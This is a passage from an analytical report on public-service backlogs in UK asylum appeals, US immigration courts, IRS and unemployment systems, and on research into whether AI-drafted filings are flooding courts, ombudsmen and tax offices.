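The queue has since shrunk quickly, to 40,168 people at the end of June 2026, which is 77% below the peak and the lowest number since June 2019. The Home Office credits more decision makers and higher productivity, among other things. The queue fell by about 51,000 people in the year to June 2026. EIN reports 85,891 claims that year, about 23,000 (21%) fewer than the year before. If claims had not fallen and officials had closed the same number, the queue would still have dropped by about 28,000, so lower arrivals explain a little under half of that year's improvement.

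Many of the cleared cases stayed in the system, because people who are refused can usually appeal to the immigration and asylum chamber of the First-tier Tribunal. The tribunal had 6,319 open asylum appeals at the end of June 2022. Four years later it had 90,341, according to Jones (2026), in *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high*. The Home Office and tribunal queues are hard to compare, because the Home Office figure counts people and one case can include a whole family. If people are converted to cases at June 2026's ratio, the Home Office queue had shrunk by about 109,000 cases since its peak. The increase in open appeals since 2022 equals about three-quarters of that reduction.

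The Ministry of Justice also attributes the steep rise in asylum appeals from late 2023 to the Home Office's work on its older claims. By the last quarter of 2025, the tribunal was receiving more immigration appeals than at any time since 2011–12, according to an earlier edition of the ministry's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*.

A higher refusal rate also added to the appeals. The share of claims granted fell from a peak of 77% in 2023 to 38%, according to the Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), a news release about the government's record. At 77%, 100,000 decisions produce 23,000 refusals, and at 38% they produce 62,000. The number of people with a reason to appeal would therefore have nearly tripled even if officials had worked no faster. Some of the refusals may have been wrong. Judges allowed 39% of the asylum appeals they decided in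 April to June 2026, though some people may have won on evidence that the Home Office never saw.

The tribunal's figures show that a backlog can keep growing even after new claims fall. In April to June 2026 the tribunal received 22,000 immigration appeals of all kinds, 21% fewer than a year earlier, and closed 17,000, 30% more than a year earlier. The queue still grew by about 5,000 in the quarter. By the end of June the tribunal had 156,000 open cases, 48% more than a year before.

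At 17,000 a quarter, the tribunal would need more than two years to close all of those cases even if no new ones arrived. Yet the appeals it closed that spring had taken 65 weeks on average. The published average is so much lower because most of the people it covers joined a shorter queue. Someone who joined at the end of June 2026 could expect to wait about 120 weeks, nearly twice as long, if the tribunal kept up the same pace and took cases in order.

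The tribunal will not hear all appeals in order. Since 12 August 2026, a 24-week timeframe has applied to certain appeals, including those from people in asylum accommodation, according to GMIAU's *decision times for immigration and asylum appeals* (2026), a notice from a legal charity in Manchester. Like the American practice of taking the newest claims first, this deadline adds no capacity. Unless the tribunal also hires judges, other appellants will wait longer.

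The government has a financial reason for choosing this group. At the end of June 2026, 93,293 people were receiving asylum support, more than twice the number waiting for a first decision. The Home Office concludes that most of them were at another stage, such as waiting for an appeal. Hotels for asylum seekers cost £9 million a day at their peak. The state pays to support people whichever queue they are in, so moving a case from one queue to another saves much less money than the drop in the first queue suggests.

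The government also plans to eventually replace the tribunal with an independent appeals body and a single route of appeal, under a bill that passed its third reading in November 2026. Ministers say this will end repeated appeals. The plan partly fits the prediction by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that an overloaded state will narrow the channel. Whether the new system does so in practice will depend on how many judges or adjudicators it has and how much of a hearing people get.

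### American courts closed cases faster, and appeals piled up

US immigration courts decide whether the government may deport someone, and hear many asylum claims in the process. The Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), the Justice Department agency that runs them, closed a record of nearly 974,000 cases in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. EOIR (2026) also reports that the backlog has fallen by more than 678,000 cases since January 2025. Welborn (2026) reports in *Immigration Court Backlog Falls Below 3.5 Million* that the total was below 3.5 million in August 2026, so it must have been a little over four million when the decline began.

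EOIR's announcement doesn't give the number of new cases, but it can be roughly estimated from the other figures. If the backlog fell at a steady pace, it shrank by around 400,000 in fiscal 2026. Since the courts closed 974,000 cases, just under 600,000 new ones must have arrived, or about six for every ten closed. The backlog would have fallen much less if new cases had kept arriving at the pace of the early 2020s, when far more people were crossing the southern border.

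The number of judges is harder to credit for the record number of asylum decisions. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), a report by a research organisation that analyses government records, found that 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, equal to 38% of the 735 employed before the Trump administration took office. Asylum decisions dropped after the firings, then rose to record levels as the government hired replacements, exceeding 14,000 in June 2026. But 743 judges decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only eight more than the courts had before, so having more judges cannot explain the record.

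The rest is mostly due to pace and policy. ABC News' *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) reports that the administration has been filling courtrooms and giving people less notice of their hearings to clear the backlog. Judges also refuse far more claims. In June 2026 they denied 94% of asylum cases and granted asylum to only 771 people. New judges are only part of the reason. Of 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, TRAC found that three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021.

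As in Britain, appeals have piled up at the next stage. The Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews immigration judges' decisions, had 325,774 pending appeals at the end of the fiscal year, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Surge in U.S. Immigration Backlog* (Soto, 2026). The Board closed nearly 46,400 cases that year, its highest total in 20 years, but its backlog still grew by about 123,000. It must therefore have received about 170,000 appeals, more than three and a half times as many as it closed. At last year's rate of closures, it would need seven years to clear the backlog even if it received no new appeals.

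The courts' 678,000 and the Board's 123,000 cover different periods, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Even so, the American system as a whole has fewer open cases than it had in January 2025, which is a gain in speed. The loss of accuracy is much harder to measure. An office can shorten its queue by giving each case less time, and the queue figures don't show whether it did that or managed its cases better. Someone who gets less notice of a hearing has less time to find a lawyer or collect evidence, and some valid claims will fail as a result. Appeals would normally correct some of those errors, but they are now the slowest part of the system.

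### How much of this involves AI?

AI has probably had little to do with these backlogs so far. Britain's queue for a first decision had already grown fivefold by 2018. Immigration appeals began to rise steeply about a year after the release of ChatGPT, but the Home Office was clearing its older claims at the same time, which could also explain the rise. Appeals then fell by 21% in the year to spring 2026, while chatbot use grew. If AI were the main cause, appeals should have kept rising.

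Schmitz and colleagues searched for flooding in 13 areas of government in each country, including immigration, asylum and visa services. Their 84 suspected cases include at least one from every area, but immigration is not among the three most common areas, and none of the ten cases they use as illustrations comes from it.

In 2025 Britain's Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, found that a barrister for two Honduran sisters seeking asylum had used AI to prepare the case and had cited judgments that did not exist. A judge has to look up each such citation before dismissing it, so the filing takes longer to handle than an honest but weak one. But a lawyer wrote this one, and a few cases like it don't show how many claimants use chatbots to write their own.

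In Britain, the tribunal struck out 17% of the immigration appeals it closed in April to June 2026 because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9% a year earlier. This might be a sign that easier filing has led more people to start appeals they are not committed to. But the share would also rise if more people could not afford the fee, or if the tribunal had caught up with its unpaid cases.

AI could still make these backlogs worse, because the tribunal has no spare time to absorb extra work. If AI-written documents made each appeal take 15% longer, the tribunal would close about 14,800 a quarter instead of 17,000, and its queue would grow by about 7,200 a quarter instead of 5,000. The true effect would be smaller, since more than half of the appeals the tribunal closes end without a judge's decision. But a chatbot that helped people set out their evidence clearly in the first claim could lead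 to better first decisions and fewer appeals, and each appeal avoided would save the tribunal more time than a chatbot is likely to add to an appeal.

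## What happened when tax and benefit offices were overwhelmed?

Immigration backlogs grew over many years, whereas US tax and unemployment offices faced a surge of cases within weeks when the COVID-19 pandemic arrived in 2020. AI did not cause the surge, but any office that suddenly has more cases than its staff can decide could face the same problems.

### The IRS and its paper returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had little spare capacity before the pandemic. Its workforce shrank by 17% between 2010 and 2021 while the number of individual returns grew by 19%, according to *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress*, published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps people with tax problems. That meant 43% more returns per employee, although electronic filing had made most returns quicker to process.

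In 2020 the IRS closed its offices for several weeks, and Congress gave it new work. By the end of 2021 it had sent 478 million stimulus payments and paid advances on a tax credit to more than 36 million families. It started the 2021 filing season with 8 million returns left over from the year before, according to *Tax Filing* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

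The relief programmes also made ordinary returns harder to process. People who had received too little stimulus money could claim the rest on their tax return, and many entered an amount that did not match the agency's records. Staff reviewed 35 million returns with errors that season, most of them related to new or changed tax credits. This resembled qualitative flooding, because returns that a computer could normally have handled alone now needed a person.

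People who filed on paper waited longest. About 17 million filed this way in 2021, some because the IRS could not accept one of their forms electronically, and employees had to type in every digit. At the end of May 2022, the agency had 21.3 million unprocessed paper returns, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate identifies key objectives, expresses concern about refund delays*. Staff were processing about 205,000 individual returns a week and had 8.2 million waiting, so they would have needed 40 weeks to finish even if no more had arrived. Before the pandemic, paper filers usually got their refunds within four to six weeks. By then, they generally waited more than six months, and many waited ten months or longer.

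The IRS processed electronic returns with errors much faster. The number of suspended returns fell from 15.8 million in May 2021 to 5.4 million a year later, partly because the agency automated some of the review.

The delays also brought in more enquiries. In the 2021 filing season, demand for phone help was about five times its 2019 level, and staff answered around 6% of the calls, according to GAO's *2022 Tax Filing* (2022). By the end of that year the IRS had about 8 million letters on hand, four times the usual number. It took an average of 251 days to deal with people's replies to its proposed tax changes, up from 74 in 2019.

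The same IRS employees answer phone calls and letters, so the agency improved one service at the expense of the other. In 2022 it moved staff to letters and cut the previous year's backlog from about 5 million to 400,000 by September, but it answered fewer than one call in five. In 2023 it prioritized the phones and answered 35% of calls, according to AP's *IRS reduces tax return backlog by 80 percent and improves customer service* (2023), but responses to paper correspondence slowed again.

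Good phone service takes a lot of staff time because someone must be free when a call comes in. IRS employees spent nearly 1.3 million hours waiting for calls in the 2023 filing season. They could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

Processing of paper returns recovered first. When the 2022 filing season ended, 13.3 million paper returns were waiting, not counting amended ones. A year later, about three years after the offices closed, the backlog was down to 2.6 million. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes this as a return to pre-pandemic levels. The recovery could have been quicker. Congress provided an extra $1.5 billion in March 2021, but about 95% of the people the IRS hired under a fast-track procedure in 2022 started work after that year's filing season. Erin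 Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, also thought the IRS should have reassigned staff and begun scanning paper returns a year earlier.

The treasury paid for the delays too, because the IRS owes interest on late refunds. Interest payments came to $3.3 billion in the 2021 fiscal year. The IRS also spent $177 million on overtime, about twice as much as the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Delays and empty desks cost IRS billions in interest and overtime* (2022). Slow processing does not account for all of the interest, since Congress sometimes creates refunds retroactively. Interest payments reached $5.3 billion in 2024, after the paper backlog had cleared, but interest rates were much higher by then.

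### The Employee Retention Credit

A second surge reached the IRS before it had recovered from the first. The Employee Retention Credit (ERC) rewarded employers for keeping staff on during the pandemic if a government order had restricted their business or their income had fallen sharply. The credit was worth up to $26,000 per employee over 2020 and 2021. Employers who had not claimed it at the time could still claim it years later by amending their payroll tax returns.

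The rules were complicated, and many small firms did not know whether they qualified. Intermediaries offered to find out and file the claim in return for a share of the refund, often around a quarter. If a firm with ten employees might receive $200,000, and an intermediary takes 25% and spends $1,000 preparing the claim, the intermediary can expect to profit from any claim with more than a 2% chance of success. Employers paid nothing unless the money arrived, so they had little reason to refuse. The IRS could demand the money back with penalties, but salespeople had no reason to stress this.

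Between December 2022 and April 2023, the number of amended returns waiting at the IRS rose from 1.5 million to 3.4 million, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate's Introductory Remarks* (2023). The credit probably explains part of the rise, but the IRS had also assigned staff to answer phones that season.

On 14 September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new Employee Retention Credit claims, at first until the end of the year. The IRS (2023) blamed aggressive marketing to employers who did not qualify. Its commissioner, Danny Werfel, had heard from tax professionals and others that a substantial share of new claims were ineligible, according to Thomson Reuters' *Werfel Stops New Employee Retention Credit Processing Amid Surge of Questionable Claims*. Staff kept working on existing claims, but the agency raised its target time for deciding them from 90 to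 180 days, according to EY's *IRS pauses the processing of employee retention credit claims* (2023). The IRS also prepared separate schemes for employers to withdraw unpaid claims and to repay money they should not have received.

The IRS used the halt to sort claims by risk. In June 2024 it announced that it had reviewed more than a million claims, worth about $86 billion. Between 10% and 20% were so clearly wrong that it expected to refuse most of them. Another 10% to 20% looked low-risk, and staff could begin paying some of these. The other 60% to 70% had enough warning signs to need further review. Nine months after the halt, computer analysis had given a fairly clear answer on only about a third of the claims.

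Employers with valid claims had to wait along with everyone else. In June 2025 Collins was still reporting delays in these claims to Congress, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2025).

The following month, Congress barred the IRS from paying any unpaid claim for the second half of 2021 that had been filed after 31 January 2024, even if the claim was valid. The original deadline had been April 2025, so some employers who qualified and filed on time lost the money. Congress also gave the IRS six years to check claims for that period and introduced penalties for promoters.

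The intermediaries told employers that the credit existed, judged whether they seemed to qualify and filled in the forms, all of which a chatbot can now do for anyone. Schmitz and colleagues expect the near-term risk of flooding to be highest where a service is financially attractive and its complexity has held down demand, and the credit met both conditions.

AI filing might bring in a smaller share of bad claims than the intermediaries did. An intermediary on commission gives up its fee when it turns away a doubtful client, whereas the company behind a chatbot takes no share of the refund and gains little from a bad claim. But if hundreds of thousands of employers each asked a chatbot to draft a claim, there would be no firm to pursue. When intermediaries filed in bulk, the IRS could warn the public about them, and prosecutors could charge the worst of them.

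A Dutch property tax reform aimed at intermediaries has the same weakness. Homeowners can object to the value their municipality puts on their home, and Schmitz and colleagues list a surge in these objections among the more severe cases linked to AI. The government responded by stopping intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of request. This reduces the firms' incentive to file, but it would not deter homeowners who write their own objections with a chatbot.

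### Unemployment insurance

State governments run unemployment insurance in the United States. Before the pandemic, a little over 200,000 people made a new claim in a typical week. At the peak, in spring 2020, about six million did, more than eight times the previous record, set in 1982.

No office keeps enough spare staff for a surge of that size. Congress also extended benefits to self-employed people, for whom states usually had no wage records to check, and at first let them qualify largely on their own word. States mostly paid quickly on little evidence rather than investigate while millions of people had no income.

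GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* puts the resulting fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid. GAO sampled payments and used a statistical model to estimate fraud in the rest. It had earlier estimated more than $60 billion by applying the low end of the Labor Department's fraud rate for the regular programme beyond that programme, a method it said called for caution. The department replied that the later model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but did not dispute that fraud had been rampant at the start.

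States had found only $5.3 billion of fraudulent overpayments, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. That is 4% to 5% of GAO's estimate. States had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of the estimate. Investigators were still opening more than 100 new cases a week in early 2023. That June, Congress cut hundreds of millions of dollars of aid that could have helped states prevent fraud, according to Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023).

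Much of the fraud used stolen identities, so states began asking claimants to prove who they were, often through a private company that compared a photo of their identity document with a photo of their face. Honest claimants also had to wait for their money while they proved their identity. Around the end of 2020, California stopped payments on more than a million claims it suspected were fraudulent, and more than half turned out to be legitimate.

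A fairly accurate emergency check that makes sense at the height of a fraud can end up stopping mostly honest people once the fraud falls. Suppose 13% of a million claims are fraudulent, and a check catches 90% of the fraud but also stops 5% of honest claims. It stops 117,000 fraudulent claims and 43,500 honest ones, so about a quarter of the people it stops are honest. If most fraudsters then give up and the fraud rate falls to 2%, the same check on another million claims stops 18,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of the people it stops are honest.

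### What the offices lost and what they recovered

The federal government could still collect tax during the surges. The IRS collected a record $5.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America. Rising prices and incomes push that figure up in most years, so a record alone is weak evidence of this. But most of the money comes in without anyone making a claim, because employers deduct tax from wages and send it to the IRS. In Hanson and Sigman's terms, the surges harmed administrative capacity much more than extractive capacity.

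Officials handling refunds, credits and benefits could not tell valid claims from invalid ones as fast as they arrived, and in that sense governments lost control. The states paid claims before verifying them and lost perhaps $100 billion or more. The IRS eventually stopped paying the Employee Retention Credit, which protected the treasury but left honest employers short of money. Both were losses of state capacity in Lindvall and Teorell's sense, because the states paid the wrong people and the IRS failed to pay some of the right ones.

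The effect on trust is harder to measure because the pandemic and bitter politics were also changing people's view of government. Schmitz and colleagues cite research showing that people's experience of public services strongly predicts how much they trust government. If so, people who waited ten months for a refund probably came to trust it less, but the queue figures don't measure by how much or for how long.

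Recovery was uneven. New unemployment claims fell as businesses reopened, but very little of the stolen money came back. The IRS returned to normal on paper returns in about three years, but its help for victims of identity theft got worse. It holds up these victims' refunds because a thief has already filed in their name. In 2022, more than 336,000 victims were waiting, generally for at least a year. At the end of the 2026 filing season, the agency had more than half a million such cases, which take 20 months on average to resolve, according to Bracken (2026), in *IRS mired in backlog of identity theft cases, report finds*.

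### The IRS with a quarter fewer staff

The IRS had about 102,000 employees before the 2025 filing season and about 74,000 at the start of the 2026 one. The Trump administration had offered employees incentives to leave as part of its effort to shrink the federal workforce. According to the *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), 31,273 people left in the year to January 2026, including about a third of the revenue agents, who audit taxpayers. Fewer audits do not reduce the taxes collected automatically, so the lost revenue would appear slowly, as people discover that they can underpay.

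GAO estimated in October 2026 that tax fraud costs the government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year (Bell, 2026, *Tax fraud losses could be as much as $304 billion a year*). That range is so wide that fraud could rise by tens of billions of dollars without anyone being sure of it.

To get through the season, the IRS hired 2,287 people to answer calls and examine returns, although 590 of them already worked there. It also ordered 1,173 employees from other units to help for 120 days, and most of them then had to stay for another 120. More than half came from senior grades, and they kept their usual pay while doing work that the agency normally gives to much more junior staff. Pressure on a front-line service can in this way reduce capacity elsewhere in an organisation.

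For most people, the 2026 tax filing season went well. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns, about as many as the year before, despite more than 100 changes to the tax code. About 98% of the returns arrived electronically, and computers processed most of those without human help. The agency said it had also cut its pending work from earlier years by nearly 20% (The Washington Times, 2026).

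People whose returns needed an employee's attention did worse. IRS systems suspended more than 14 million returns during processing, and about 1.1 million people received their refunds later than normal, after an average wait of about 5.5 weeks. Employees answered 21% of the 48.1 million calls, compared with 25% a year earlier, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). The IRS suspended 2.6 million returns on suspicion of identity theft, and staff answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to a special line for people who needed to prove their identity to get their refund. As in California, a check meant to stop thieves delayed payments to people who were owed money, and too few staff were available to release them.

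The season suggests that the number of tax returns matters much less to the IRS than the number that need staff attention. If AI leads more people to file ordinary electronic returns, the agency could probably absorb them. Amended returns, disputes and letters take staff time, and chatbots help people produce all of these.

### Claims made with AI

Schmitz and colleagues name tax returns among the services most exposed to flooding, although they note that a limit of one return a year would cap the extra volume. But in the United States, people can usually amend a return for about three years after filing it. According to Kiplinger's *People Are Using AI to Find Bigger Tax Refunds*, users of X have been sharing examples of chatbots that found overlooked deductions in returns they had already filed. One user said their refund grew after they asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to check the return. In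 its *Dirty Dozen tax scams for 2026*, the IRS tells people not to rely on AI for complex tax questions. These sources show that people use AI to look for refunds, but not how many then file amended returns.

False claims can spread widely without AI. By September 2025 the IRS (2025) had imposed more than 32,000 penalties, averaging about $5,000 each and totaling over $162 million, on people who followed social media posts about tax credits they did not qualify for. Some posts told people to file amended returns, ignore the agency's letters or answer them with false information. *IRS warns of tribal tax credit scams* (Cohn, 2026) reports that a year later the agency was warning about promoters who sold "Tribal Tax Credits" that do not exist in federal law. A chatbot could reduce such claims by telling people that the credit is not real, or increase them by helping people fill in the form.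 The penalty figures do not separate claims written with AI from the others.

The few clearest documented cases of AI in tax disputes come from British tribunals. *AI at the tax tribunal*, published by the Scottish chartered accountants' body ICAS, discusses three between 2023 and 2026. In the latest, the taxpayer spoke for himself, but a firm of chartered accountants had written the argument. The tax authority said that the argument's summaries of five earlier cases were inaccurate and that AI had produced them. Someone had to do the extra work of reading the five cases to find the errors, but three disputes in about three years are too few to overwhelm the tribunal.

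A pending American lawsuit could lead to far more claims. In *Kwong v. United States*, a federal court held that the pandemic had suspended tax deadlines for about three and a half years, so the IRS should not have charged penalties for filing or paying late in that period. If the ruling survives an appeal, many people could be owed refunds, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service has made protecting their rights one of its priorities. Many of the refunds would be small, and few people would attempt the necessary legal argument without help. A chatbot can write that argument in a minute, but IRS staff would have to check each claim against the person's account.

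## Is AI already raising the number and length of filings?

A handful of AI-written tax disputes is too small a sample to draw conclusions about government as a whole. Schmitz and colleagues searched more widely, covering 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries, including Brazil, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US.

### How 2,288 services became 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues gave an AI model with web search a country and an area, such as health services in France, and it listed services that people's use of AI might be straining. This produced 2,288 candidates. AI models then gathered evidence on nearly all of them and reviewed it sceptically, and a researcher made the final decision on each case. The search cost about $200 in computing.

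A case had to pass three tests. There had to be a specific, plausible way for AI to make filing easier, such as writing a complaint that someone could then send online. Official statements or another good source had to show a matching change in demand, and rising numbers alone did not count. Officials or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper, had to have attributed the change to AI. Of the candidates, 84 passed, fewer than one in 25, mostly because nobody had publicly attributed the others to AI. The largest group, 19 cases, came from courts and legal services.

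Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. The dataset includes only surges that someone had blamed on AI, so the 69% does not show how often the blame was correct. Schmitz and colleagues argue that officials in so many countries and services are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. That is reasonable, but officials read the same news about chatbots, and those with a backlog have a reason to blame an outside cause. They are probably more reliable about the style of filings than about the number due to AI. Staff who read letters all day notice when the letters change, but they cannot see how many of the writers would have written anyway.

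This may be why longer or more complicated filings dominate the dataset. Schmitz and colleagues classed 76 cases (90%) as qualitative flooding, where filings become harder to handle, and 50 (60%) as quantitative flooding, where there are more of them. These counts include 42 cases that were both. Easily generated text was behind 87% of the cases, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Officials would struggle to spot such agents, because a form with fixed boxes looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in, and the extra volume could have many other causes.

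Some Brazilians have sent in AI-made medical certificates with their disability claims, which shows how work can grow without more claims. Schmitz and colleagues class the case as qualitative flooding only, since someone now has to check whether a doctor wrote each certificate. The government has responded with better tools for detecting fakes. It is unclear how common the fakes are.

Only 25 of the 84 cases have any yearly volume data, and some of the 12 series that Schmitz and colleagues chart began rising before ChatGPT's release. Press accounts have made the findings sound firmer. Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian news report, describes most of the 84 cases as roughly flat until 2022 and then rising ever faster, which cannot be known when fewer than a third of them have volume data. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers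 warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports a warning that public authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly.

Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to loosen the duty to respond, but they call the strain moderate and smaller than mass comment campaigns have caused in the past. The strain was heavier for German social courts, Dutch property tax objections, and civil claims in Britain and South Korea. As with the Employee Retention Credit, filers usually stood to gain money, and the difficulty of filing had been the main limit on the number of filings. Even so, Schmitz and colleagues think operational collapse is unlikely.

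They admit several limits. They collected only positive cases, so they cannot say what share of services AI is flooding, or whether the problem is worse in one country than another. They gave the AI models instructions in English, which may have caused them to miss cases reported in other languages. No second person classified the cases independently, and some invented details may have survived the checks. They counted a case only if someone blamed AI, which probably excluded many real cases and may have let in some false ones.

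### What AI would have to explain

A rise in filings can have several causes. If AI caused all of a rise from *A* to *B* filings a year, then (*B* − *A*)/*B* of the new total must come from people who would not have filed without it. For a service whose filings have doubled, that share is half. It excludes people who would have complained anyway and only used a chatbot for the wording. The larger the share, the less likely it is that AI was the only cause.

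### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes over benefits such as unemployment support and social assistance. Schmitz and colleagues report that some courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. That figure appears to cover only urgent applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, gives 55% as the rise in those applications. Claimants file them to get a quick provisional order, because an ordinary claim can take more than a year.

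Ordinary claims in North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts rose by 9.3% in 2025, to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). That is well below the 89,384 claims of 2018. Claims rose by 11,804 that year, more than twice the 2025 increase, and years before people could use AI chatbots to draft them. VdK (2026), a German welfare association, attributes the waves of claims in 2018 and 2019 to billing disputes between hospitals and health insurers.

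Billing disputes may again be adding to the number of filings. Bavaria's government reports more of them after recent rulings by the Federal Social Court, in an answer published by the state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag. In Saxony, new social court cases rose by 8.2% in 2025, mainly in basic income, unemployment benefit and social assistance, according to Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*. A weak economy would produce this pattern, but AI might too, since people on basic income can seldom pay a lawyer.

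Germany also has a shortage of lawyers who specialise in social law, which a parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2026) lists as one of the main reasons for AI-written applications. There are 1,619 such lawyers, compared with 11,314 in employment law. The shortage supports the AI explanation because it gives people a reason to turn to a chatbot.

The timing also suggests that AI is contributing. New social court cases across Germany fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024. Hesse's seven social courts received almost 20% more cases in 2025, and the increase continued in early 2026, according to Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit (2026). In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), the court's president writes that many signs suggest AI was largely responsible for the sudden rise in urgent applications, especially in the second half of 2025.

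The strongest clue is that urgent applications rose 55% while ordinary claims rose 9%. If more people had simply lost benefits, the two should have grown at about the same rate. A chatbot can tell someone whose payment has stopped that an urgent application exists and then draft it, which could explain the gap. A wave of sudden benefit cuts might also explain it, because more people would be unable to wait. For AI to explain the whole 55% rise, about 35% of the urgent applications in 2025 would have to come from people who would not otherwise have filed one. That share is high but possible, and the judges' association blames AI for only part of the rise. AI probably had much less to do with the rise in ordinary claims.

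The courts have mostly kept up. The social court in Gelsenkirchen decides an urgent application in about 0.8 months, almost the same as before, according to Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). In Duisburg the average case took 13.65 months in 2025, down from 14.8. Detmold received 11% more cases but reduced its backlog by 1.4%, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*.

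Across North Rhine-Westphalia, however, the courts closed about 5% fewer ordinary claims in 2025 than in 2024, and the backlog of these claims grew by about 3,500. If they had closed as many as in 2024, the backlog would hardly have grown. Judges may have put urgent applications first, leaving less time for ordinary claims. Some filings also take far longer to read than they used to, and Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages.

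Saxony's success rates don't clearly show whether AI is bringing in weaker claims. Claimants won 21.2% of the claims that its judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, but the rate had already fallen from 26.3% in 2022. Ordinary claims take 16 months on average in North Rhine-Westphalia. If Saxony's courts are similar, judges decided few of the 2025 filings that year.

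The next figures will be no clearer about AI's effect. According to the German newspaper taz, Germany has since replaced Bürgergeld, its main basic-income benefit, with a harsher scheme. People who lose money under the new rules have a reason to sue whether or not they use AI.

### The English Housing Ombudsman

The Housing Ombudsman settles disputes between social housing tenants in England and their landlords. Complaints to it rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов. If AI caused the whole rise, 63% of the 2025 complaints came from people who would not have complained without AI.

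English tenants also had reasons unrelated to AI to complain more. From October 2022 they could go straight to the ombudsman after their landlord's final answer, without waiting eight weeks or going through an MP or councillor. In mid-November a coroner found that mould in a housing association flat had killed a two-year-old boy, Awaab Ishak. The case drew intense public attention to damp and mould and led to a change in social housing law. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the coroner's finding, so the two events fall at almost the same point on a chart of complaints. The government then ran advertisements telling tenants how to complain.

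Housing law cannot explain why other complaints bodies are busier too. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum, a journalist who specialises in freedom of information, obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British bodies that handle complaints about areas such as pensions, legal services, banks and the health service. Each series fluctuates, but the general trend is upward. Chatbots would affect all of these bodies at once, but so would worse services or a greater general willingness to complain, as Rosenbaum acknowledges. None of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence for it circumstantial and anecdotal.

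A technical problem can also distort a trend, as one of the series shows. The Pensions Ombudsman's online form was unavailable for a time in mid-2023, and complaints rose sharply when it came back. People had waited for the form to return, which fits the idea that ease of filing affects when people file. But any growth rate measured from those months would be meaningless.

It seems likely that the new complaint rules and the publicity over mould caused most of the rise in housing complaints, at least in the first years, and that AI added to the rise once it was under way. The annual totals do not show how much AI added.

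### The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) passes people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit reporting companies and publishes many of them. According to Сизов, complaints rose fivefold between 2022 and 2025. If AI caused the whole rise, 80% of the 2025 complaints would have to come from people who would not have complained without it.

Rosenbaum cites an American study that found signs of AI-generated text in 18% of complaints to the bureau. Suppose the bureau received 100 complaints in 2022 and 500 in 2025. If 18% of the 500 contained AI text, that would be 90 complaints. Even if none of those 90 people would have complained without AI, they would account for less than a quarter of the increase. This ceiling is rough because the study probably covers an earlier period than the 2025 total, and the share has probably grown since.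 A chatbot can also persuade someone to complain in their own words, which no analysis of the text would detect.

Most complaints to the bureau concern credit reports. For years, credit repair firms and online guides have given people standard letters for disputing entries on these reports, and copying one takes no more effort than asking a chatbot. In early 2025, overdue student loans also began to reappear on credit reports after a long pause during the pandemic, which gave many borrowers something to dispute.

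AI may still have made this older practice more effective. A company can recognise 500 copies of the same letter, but a chatbot can word each one differently. Rosenbaum also notes that AI may be particularly useful to people who are less proficient in English, some of whom would otherwise have had trouble complaining. In this series, though, the known AI share falls further short of the growth than in the other three.

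### British information requests

The UK Cabinet Office counted 94,526 FOI requests to 39 central government bodies in 2025, the most in any year since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). That is about 23,600 a quarter, up from just under 15,000 in 2022. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer suspect a link with AI.

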